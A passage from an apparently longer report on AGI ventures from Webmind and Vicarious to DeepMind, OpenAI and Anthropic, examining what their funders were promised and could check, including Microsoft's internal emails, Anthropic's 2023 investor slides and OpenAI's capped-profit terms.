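In his 2001 appeal, Goertzel listed a small Israeli firm, Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, or Ai, as a direct competitor. Jason Hutchens, a former colleague of his from Perth, ran its engineering. Hutchens's group wanted its program, HAL, to learn to talk as a child does, by picking up statistical patterns from conversation, and HAL came to chatter somewhat like a toddler. Goertzel thought the method lacked deep understanding. Ai never showed the public a program that talked like an adult, and there is no documented case of it promising a backer a date, so this report counts it as an aspiration that failed technically.

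Another of Goertzel's acquaintances, Peter Voss, founded Adaptive AI in 2001. Voss had an explanation for why so few people were building general AI. In his estimate, 80 per cent of AI researchers did not want to work on it. Of those who did, 80 per cent gave in to pressure from journals and grant-makers to do something else, and of the remainder 80 per cent started from wrong ideas. That leaves

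0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or eight researchers in a thousand, nearly all of them short of money. Voss may have been right about the pressures. But a funder who accepts this argument can no longer learn anything by asking other experts, because it dismisses most of them in advance.

Voss's companies have twice moved into automated customer service. Adaptive AI led to SmartAction, which sold it. Around 2019, a newer prototype gave demos that Voss calls impressive in *The Secret is Out*, and he took that technology to call centres too. Staff added rules by hand to make it reliable quickly, which he describes as knowingly stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap". He has since removed the rules and begun another project to reach adult-level general intelligence. Call-centre clients could check the service they bought, but the public record contains no dated promise of general AI to his investors.

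### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the donor-funded Singularity Institute in 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own code. Each version would be better at writing the next, so a modest start might quickly lead to a machine far more capable than people.

The institute estimated on an early page of its website that its AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This comes close to a dated promise because the institute was asking the public for donations, though it made the uncertainty clear by calling the estimate a "best guess".

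Yudkowsky abandoned the plan because he came to believe that a self-improving machine would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute turned to that problem. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and its leaders now campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Donors could read the institute's papers, but they had no way to measure progress towards a seed AI and no claim on their money. Someone who gave in 2001 to bring about the singularity got nearly the opposite, though a donor whose aim was the good of humanity may think the institute spent the money well.

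### Companies that copied the brain

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot pocket computer, started Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. They believed that the whole outer layer of the brain uses one general method to learn sequences and predict what comes next, and that a computer could use it too. The company sold software that detected unusual behaviour in computer systems. Work on its theory of the brain has since moved to a separate non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project. Numenta promised brain research and useful software but set no date for general AI, so it is not included in the tally.

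George left and in 2010 founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. They said publicly that they wanted to build a machine that could learn from a few examples, as people do, but gave no date for it. They raised well over $100 million from investors who included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. Four years later it published the method in the journal *Science*, which gave its backers and other researchers something to check. The method solved about two-thirds of one common type of CAPTCHA after very little training. This was a real result in vision, but much weaker evidence about whether the same method would lead to general intelligence.

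By then Vicarious was turning to software for industrial robots. Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million, and George and some of the researchers went to Google DeepMind. The price was probably less than investors had put in, though early investors may have done better than the rest.

### Founders who could pay for themselves

In 2014 Marek Rosa, a Slovak video game developer, put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI, a Prague company that aimed to develop general AI as fast as possible. No delivery date is on record. His researchers planned to teach a program skills one at a time, so that each skill helped it learn the next. GoodAI has since worked on language-model agents, a game with AI characters, and drones. Because Rosa was both founder and funder, he did not have to persuade anyone to back the company, could see all its work, and could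 change its aim without breaking a promise to anyone else.

John Carmack, who programmed the games *Doom* and *Quake*, raised $20 million for his laboratory, Keen Technologies, in 2022. He could have paid for it himself, but he thought that having other people's money at risk would make him more disciplined. He has worked on agents that learn continuously from experience, and in 2025 he showed a robot that played old Atari games by watching a screen and moving a real joystick.

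In early 2023 Carmack estimated a 60 per cent chance of general AI by 2030 and a 95 per cent chance by 2050, instead of promising it. The first date is still more than three years away. His investors can check his calibration, although a single forecast won't tell them much. The forecast also covered the whole field, so it could be right even if his company, Keen, contributed nothing.

### Adept and Inflection

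Adept, which former Google and OpenAI researchers started in 2022, described itself as building general intelligence. It trained a model to use ordinary software, so that a user could type a request and the program would click through the steps. Investors, who could try this themselves, put in about $415 million over two rounds. The company set no public date for general AI.

In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team, and licensed the company's technology. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have taken a lot of effort to raise money for larger models. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million, roughly enough to repay investors. Adept's product had worked in demonstrations, but nobody had found out whether the approach would lead to general AI.

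Inflection made a similar deal three months earlier. Its founders, including Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had raised about $1.5 billion for a friendly chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence. Investors reportedly made a small profit, and the remaining company turned to business customers. Inflection should also be excluded from the record because it had promised a personal assistant for everyone, not general AI.

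### Verses and the open letter

On 19 December 2023, VERSES, a Vancouver company with shares traded on the Cboe exchange in Canada and over the counter in the United States, announced in a press release that it had found a new path to general AI (VERSES, 2023). The same day, it published a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES invoked a clause in OpenAI's charter, under which it said it qualified for OpenAI's help. The clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to general AI first.

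Its method, active inference, came from its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An active inference program keeps a model of how hidden causes, s, produce what it observes, o. It revises its beliefs and chooses actions so as to avoid being surprised, which means it has to estimate how probable an observation was:

p(o) = Σ p(o, s), added up over every possible s

With many hidden causes this sum runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, so practical programs have to approximate it.

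Verses claimed a "significant internal breakthrough" on this problem and said its agents often beat the best deep learning while using far less data. The letter included no measurements. Verses also described itself as in "the early stages" of development, which is hard to reconcile with a charter clause about projects that are close to success. The letter gave no date, but Verses may have had timelines privately, since it invited OpenAI to examine its "near-term goals and timelines".

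*Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (Wright, 2023) covered the letter for The Drum, a marketing trade publication. Readers were unimpressed in *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One wondered what the hard data showed, and another thought that a company close to general AI would demonstrate a product instead of buying an advertisement. VERSES's chief executive, Gabriel René, softened the claim a little in *Letter from the CEO*, writing that "the end goal is not AGI" but what civilisation could achieve with it.

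Verses later published results on the code-breaking game Mastermind and on simple video games. Outsiders could test these results, but success at small games is far from general intelligence. In 2025 the company consolidated its shares, a step that usually follows a steep fall in price. By then, investors who had bought around the time of the letter and kept their shares had lost most of their money.

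The company's shareholders had better legal protection than most backers of general AI, because a listed company has to publish accounts and disclose important news. They could also sell their shares on any trading day. But the accounts covered cash and losses, and the share price reflected what other investors believed. Most of those investors knew no more about the breakthrough than the shareholders did.

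### What the backers could check

In most of these cases backers could check something, but it was seldom the claim about general AI.

| Group | What backers could check | What happened to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Sales and market forecasts | The system was too slow, then money ran out |
| Ai | Conversations with its program | Failed to get far beyond toddler talk |
| Adaptive AI and successors | Call-centre service | Changed product, then resumed |
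| Singularity Institute | Published papers | Leaders decided it was unsafe |
| Vicarious | Published vision results | Changed product, then sold |
| GoodAI | Everything, for its founder | Changed product |
| SingularityNET | The marketplace and token price | Continues without human-level AI |
| Keen | Research demonstrations | Date not yet reached |
| Adept | A working demonstration | Amazon hired much of the team |
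| Verses | Accounts, then game results | Claim unproven, shares fell |

Webmind and Ai are the clearest technical failures, though Webmind closed before its deadline. The other groups changed their plans, or a larger company hired their people, before anyone could test their central claims. These cases are therefore weaker evidence against the technical ideas than the number of broken promises suggests. They give more reason to doubt that small companies are a good way to test such ideas, since a company that needs income will usually move its best people to whatever sells.

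Financial results followed a different pattern from technical results. Adept's investors roughly broke even because Amazon wanted its engineers. Webmind's engineers were also its most valuable asset, but few companies were hiring in April 2001.

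## Court exhibits and pitch documents from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three laboratories that now lead the field, left better evidence than Webmind of what their backers heard and thought before funding them. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public the emails in which Microsoft's executives argued about whether to pay for OpenAI's work. Reporters obtained the slides that Anthropic showed investors in 2023. The evidence on DeepMind is weaker because much of it comes from what its chief executive told a biographer years later, but its founders did publish forecasts at the time.

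### DeepMind's two-step plan

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told a Stanford audience, in an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, that by solving intelligence they meant building general AI. He remembered that the few British venture capitalists he approached were "quite confused".

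Investors had good reasons to decline. DeepMind's plan named no product, and the company's founders thought general AI was about 20 years away, whereas a venture fund usually has to return its investors' money in about ten. An investor who asked an expert might have been put off further. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his approach was "just nonsense", according to *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter article based on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

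In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in San Francisco. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling on stage before he could say that he wanted to build "AGI". He also hoped to meet Peter Thiel, a wealthy investor and strong chess player. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had spent a year preparing a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and that it got him an invitation to pitch the next day. That December Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, paid about $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind. Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, called this "a derisively small amount", but the founders had no better offer.

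Another early backer, David Gammon, would invest only if Hassabis and Suleyman came to his house and explained the company to his wife and three sons, the youngest about fourteen. The family voted unanimously to invest. This was unusual due diligence, but hardly worse than Thiel's. Both men learned that the founders were clever and could explain themselves, though nobody in 2010 could have learned whether the technology would work.

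Hassabis said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that DeepMind's founders expected general AI to take about 20 years, extrapolating from the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Thiel or anyone else could have read forecasts like these, but no pitch document promising investors a date has come to light, so DeepMind counts here as a funded promise without a date.

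Legg also made a shorter-term prediction at the end of 2011, when he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind came close in May 2022, more than two years after that deadline, with Gato. This single network could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

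Unlike Lenat and Goertzel, DeepMind's founders have hardly moved their predicted date for general AI in sixteen years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis as saying in 2026 that they were "pretty much on track". By October he expected general AI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. In November, Digg reported that Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The date could still be wrong, and Legg's target may have become easier. His 2011 forecast was for human-level AI, while The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform.

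### Atari and the sale to Google

DeepMind's backers eventually got a result they could check. The company wanted a program to learn old Atari games using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. It started with Pong, and for months the program lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. Hassabis wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and it was soon winning matches.

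Atari games were a shrewd choice for DeepMind because many investors had grown up with them, but Thiel's partners at Founders Fund still wanted to know what the product was. In 2013 the fund withdrew a promised $10 million from a $65 million round, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll before Hassabis found replacement funding.

Google's Alan Eustace had recently written to Hassabis on behalf of Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend his career trying to build another Google or use the existing one to build general AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. At dinner, Hassabis tested him by praising augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those as about AI, and Hassabis concluded that his enthusiasm meant little. Musk also made an offer but lacked the computers DeepMind needed.

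Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or about $658 million. Hassabis received $136 million. Even if later rounds had cut Founders Fund's stake from nearly half to a tenth, the fund would have collected about $65 million, or 28 times its first $2.3 million. DeepMind had not built general AI and, as Thiel's partners had said, had nothing to sell. That didn't matter to Google, which wanted the researchers and was willing to wait.

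Google waited longer for a return on its purchase of DeepMind. The laboratory's staff soon cost $260 million a year, and it gave away one of its greatest successes, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, which won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Google now sells DeepMind's Gemini 4, which competes with the best models.

### The billion dollars that OpenAI announced

Musk's failure to buy DeepMind helped lead to the creation of OpenAI, its main rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that people were almost certainly going to build AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The following month he proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to "create the first general AI". These emails later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

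OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit in December 2015. Altman offered Musk and the other donors an aspiration. In public, OpenAI was more guarded, stating that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

The one firm number in the announcement was the $1 billion that OpenAI said its backers, including Musk, Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed. Musk had asked for a figure of that size in an email the month before, arguing that $100 million would make them sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of roughly $135 million, or about 13 or 14 per cent of the announced sum.

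In this case the funders broke a promise to the project. OpenAI had warned that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the pledged $1 billion in the first few years, which made the shortfall less obvious. Musk stopped his regular donations in 2017 after the other founders refused to give him control, and left the board in February 2018. That December he told them that OpenAI had no chance of mattering alongside DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed "billions per year immediately", a roughly accurate estimate of the cost.

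### What Microsoft's executives thought in 2017

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of OpenAI from its announcement and was annoyed to see Amazon's name on it. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that OpenAI's first deal with Amazon gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. In August 2016 Altman negotiated a similar discount from Microsoft. In slides prepared at the time, Microsoft's staff listed the reasons for wanting OpenAI as a customer: winning a well-known name from Amazon, a "halo effect" for Microsoft's new cloud service, and access to developers and start-ups. They also noted that OpenAI, as a non-profit, had no need to make money.

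The discount did not last long. OpenAI was training a program to beat the best human players at Dota 2, a team video game. In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers. In August Altman sent Nadella a written pitch for computing that would cost about $300 million at list prices. He predicted "major new breakthroughs" and said the work would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI.

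This promise was fairly easy to check, since a team of programs would either beat a professional team or not. The larger claim, about general AI, reached Microsoft indirectly. Nadella told colleagues that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, but that Musk, judging by what he was "telling everyone", thought OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in general AI. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes the emails.

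Nadella's experts disagreed with Musk. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough was imminent. Microsoft expected to lose about $150 million on the proposed deal. Jason Zander, who ran the cloud business, expected some good publicity from Altman and Musk but refused to "take a complete bath" to get it. Eric Horvitz, later the chief scientist, had suggested collaborating on ways to help human thinkers instead of beating them, but had sensed little interest.

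Microsoft declined, and OpenAI turned to Google for computers. In January 2018 Microsoft's executives were still discussing whether to offer a smaller deal, mostly because OpenAI's people had been seen in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips, but he worried that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Microsoft publicly. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would do that and then invent something big that a competitor could use.

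Shum and Scott judged the claim about general AI correctly, since no such breakthrough followed. Altman delivered on the smaller promise in April 2019, when OpenAI's programs beat the reigning world champions at a slightly restricted version of Dota 2. Microsoft could have judged both claims correctly and still learned little about the work that turned out to be most valuable. In 2018 a few OpenAI researchers had published GPT, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, but it had hardly come up in the talks about Dota.

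### Why Microsoft paid in 2019

In March 2018 OpenAI told Microsoft that it planned a commercial arm. Scott wondered in an email whether the big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. He testified in May 2026 that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, a donor who sat on Microsoft's board. Over dinner with Altman later in 2018, Scott learned that Hoffman was himself investing in the new company. GeekWire reported from the trial that this settled Scott's worry about Hoffman, but Microsoft still had technical, financial and legal checks to do.

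By June 2019 Scott had come to support the investment. He wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had looked into how Google trained its models and got "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, Scott argued that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and lacked the experience and talent to catch up safely alone. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what sort of data centres to build, as Google's own researchers did for Google.

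Gates was not convinced and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Hood was interested in the cloud revenue. She wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make much more from renting computers to it than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had decided OpenAI's work on language models was the most promising line of research. That is probably true, but he testified after ChatGPT had made the decision look good, so his account deserves less weight than the emails of the time.

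None of these reasons depends on general AI being possible. If language models had improved for a few years and then stopped, Microsoft would still have learned how to build the data centres and closed some of the gap with Google. General AI was prominent only in public statements. When the companies announced the investment in July 2019, Altman said that creating general AI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella expressed similar ambitions.

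Belief in general AI may still have been a minor motive. The contract had an AGI clause that could have cut Microsoft off from later models, and someone at Microsoft must have thought about whether that would ever happen. Musk's lawyers chose which documents to file, and their case was about a charity, so they had no particular reason to include an executive's thoughts on when machines would match people. On the available evidence, though, the main motive was fear of Google, followed by the needs of the cloud business. Losing OpenAI to Amazon had been a worry in 2018 but was less prominent by 2019.

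Microsoft's later payments resembled staged funding, with sales as the agreed result. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes for 2022 that $100 million in revenue was the goal people inside the company cited most often. Altman had told staff that OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. In April 2022, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had given Microsoft, then a small supplier, the software business for its personal computers.

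In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. If the only alternative was to lose everything, that bet was worthwhile at any chance of success better than

13 / 92 ≈ 14 per cent

and the success in question was a profitable business. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake of about 27 per cent at roughly $135 billion. The true cost was higher than $13 billion, because Microsoft had also built data centres for OpenAI. One of its executives put all spending related to the partnership at more than $100 billion by June 2026, but Microsoft can use many of those data centres for other customers.

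### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024. He argued that his donations, worth between $38 million and $44 million, had created a charitable trust, meaning that the recipient had to use the money for a stated public purpose. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached the trust by turning the laboratory into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding them. He wanted as much as $150 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company unwound.

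OpenAI's lawyers answered that the money had come without conditions. They also produced evidence that Musk had supported a for-profit company in 2017, so long as he controlled it, and pointed out that he had started a competing one, xAI, before he sued. Microsoft had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk" in its checks before investing, but a Microsoft witness could not say whether anyone there had checked that the deal complied with non-profit law. Nadella called the OpenAI foundation one of the largest non-profits in the world, but conceded that he knew of no full-time employees it had before March 2026.

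On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether they had enriched themselves unfairly.

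Musk called the jury's finding that he had sued too late "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge considered lateness a question of fact and thought plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeal may be difficult, because appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings with that much support.

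Musk's grievance was about who would own and control any general AI that OpenAI built. OpenAI had never promised to build it by a certain date, so nobody in the case argued that it had missed a deadline. A donor who cares about ownership and control needs a written agreement on them when making the gift. Musk had no such agreement, so he had to rely on old emails, and he waited too long to bring his claim.

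### Anthropic's slides

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's early money came largely from people who worried about the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a first round of $124 million, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Anthropic had to find more conventional investors. TechCrunch obtained the slides Anthropic was showing these investors and described them in April 2023.

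In the slides, Anthropic promised a large step, a model it called Claude-Next, but not general AI. It attached numbers and dates to some of its claims.

| Claim in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude-Next would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day | Impossible to score |
| It would need about 10²⁵ calculations to train | Probably reached in 2024 |
| It would require $1 billion of spending over 18 months | The company spent more, but its best model of the period cost far less |
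| Such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy | Begun, mainly in software |
| Companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch | Too early to settle |

There was no scale on which to measure the first claim, though it sounds precise. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, already answered about 86 per cent of the questions correctly on a popular test of general knowledge, so no later model could do ten times as well on that test. Claude clearly became much more capable over the next few years, but an investor could not have used this claim to show whether Anthropic had succeeded.

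The second can be checked against outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice the amount on Anthropic's slide. Anthropic was therefore promising to catch up in scale with a model OpenAI had already built. Investors could not have known that, because OpenAI kept the figure secret. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was probably large enough to meet the target.

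The 18 months ended in about October 2024. Amodei later wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model that summer, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company spent well over a billion dollars on training, staff, experiments and serving customers. The slide's cost estimate was therefore too low if it meant the company's whole budget, and much too high if it meant a single model.

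The claim about automation would be hard to call false because it contains the word "could", and it has held up reasonably well in software. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the code its staff added in September. Other industries are further behind. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December.

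The last claim mattered most to investors because it gave them a reason to invest immediately. Anthropic wrote that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far no single company has built a lasting lead. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. But the slide referred to "companies" in the plural, so Anthropic could argue that it was right if the same three are still ahead in 2028 and no one else has joined them.

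Anthropic's investors do not need to wait for a return. The company raised $450 million in May 2023 at a reported value of about $4.1 billion. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. That is more than 400 times the 2023 value, though an early investor's gain would be smaller because Anthropic issued many new shares in between.

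The administrators of FTX, the bankrupt exchange, had to sell its stake of about 8 per cent in Anthropic in 2024. They received some $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. If they had been able to keep the stake, and later share issues had cut it to 2 per cent, it would have been worth about $35 billion.

### Does general AI exist yet?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), the Google veterans Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had achieved general intelligence when they became able to do many kinds of task that nobody had specifically trained them for. They compared the models to the first general-purpose computers of the 1940s, which were slow and unreliable but the same kind of machine as today's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that because no human is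 good at everything, it is unfair to demand that of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

The laboratories' case has grown stronger in 2026, as all three have had models solve problems that had defeated experts for years. In early November a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an old problem about the limits of quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider. Later that month OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. The researcher Sophie Huiberts had considered it one of the two big open questions in optimisation. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, which AI agents found with a mathematician's guidance, according to Radar Digital. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,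 which was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, was also found with AI in November.

Hassabis still denies that general AI has arrived. In 2026 he said that AI still needed to learn continuously, plan over long periods, remember better and perform more consistently. He has proposed giving a model only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. This is a severe test, since almost nobody alive in 1911 could have done it. His other objections are more persuasive, because a new employee of ordinary ability gets better at a job over several months and remembers last week's mistakes, and people rely on this so much that they hardly notice it.

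Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a laboratory can let a model try millions of times and reward it when it succeeds. Nobody can do this for managing a hospital. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the proofs are weaker evidence of general ability than they seem, much as chess programs once were.

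The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is probably the best single measure of how well AI does ordinary paid work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video editing, and asked judges whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about double the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

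Both sides can cite this figure. Claude fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects, a poor record for something that is supposed to do the full range of human intellectual work. But each professional was a specialist, and an architect who also had to edit the video and design the video game would probably do much worse than 41 per cent overall. The two sides disagree partly about whether to compare the machine with one typical person or with the whole workforce.

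### Scoring the three laboratories

The answer changes with the definition, and the definitions in use differ a good deal.

| Definition | Reached by December 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence at a wide range of tasks without special training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, by about 2023 | One model handles most subjects and kinds of request |
| Minimal AGI, the mental tasks that most people can do (Legg) | Disputed, probably not quite | Weak at learning on the job and at long, unsupervised work |
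| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index |
| Full AGI, the whole range of human thought including its greatest achievements (Legg) | No | Superb in mathematics, uneven elsewhere |

The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter is harder to satisfy than the table suggests. It requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people, while the Remote Labor Index also counts work that is only as good. The index also leaves out physical jobs, a large part of the economy. But the score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, so the "no" may not last long. Legg's minimal standard is the hardest to judge because he has not set a pass mark. His forecast of a 65 per cent chance before 2028 implies that he thinks machines have not met the standard yet.

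DeepMind has kept its promise only under the first definition. Under the others, the promise is unfulfilled but not yet broken, because the founders' 20 years end in 2030. Hassabis and Legg's forecast could prove to be one of the very few accurate long-range forecasts in the history of AI, or it could fail as Lenat's and Goertzel's did.

The word "first" in Altman's email to Musk affects how OpenAI's record is judged. On the loosest definition of general AI, OpenAI can reasonably claim to have built the first one with GPT-4 or one of the models just before it. On any stricter definition the race is still open, and Anthropic and Google are at least level with OpenAI. Musk paid for OpenAI's early years because he wanted a counterweight to Google, and OpenAI did become one.

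Of the three companies, Anthropic promised investors the least about general AI, and it has delivered a fair part of what it promised. It has built a much stronger model, begun to automate work, and become one of the leaders, though rivals could still catch up. None of the three has yet built a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, but early backers who kept their shares have done extremely well.

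## Contracts, prospectuses and funding announcements since 2019

Microsoft's executives could be frank about OpenAI in their emails, but companies word contracts and share offerings more carefully because someone may have to pay or sue over them.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

In March 2019, four months before Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while its non-profit board stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any further returns would go to the non-profit.

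TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $500 million.

The cap also limited how much the prospect of a huge return could justify investing when success was unlikely. An investor who could receive at most 100 times their stake would need a better than 1 per cent chance of success to expect a profit. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its backers, and without a cap an investor could have used that expectation to justify investing at almost any odds.

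Investors also had to agree that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. In a later version, for the subsidiary that took Microsoft's money, OpenAI advised investors to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Investors therefore took the unusual risk that they might gain nothing even if OpenAI did exactly what it had promised.

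In May 2019 Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. OpenAI gave them no date for this. Until it had built the system, it planned to develop technology rather than products. That plan lasted until June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its language models.

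OpenAI negotiated lower caps on returns with later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap for new investors was down to a single-digit multiple of their investment. The company reportedly agreed afterwards to raise the caps by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years. The caps may not have mattered much to some of the largest backers. Fortune (2024) suggested that the technology companies then considering an investment mostly wanted to stay close to OpenAI and secure access to its models. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares when it reorganised in October 2025.

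### The AGI clause

An AGI clause changes the parties' rights or payments once general AI arrives. In 2019, Microsoft accepted one that limited its license from OpenAI to "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison collected the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) on the day the clause apparently ended.

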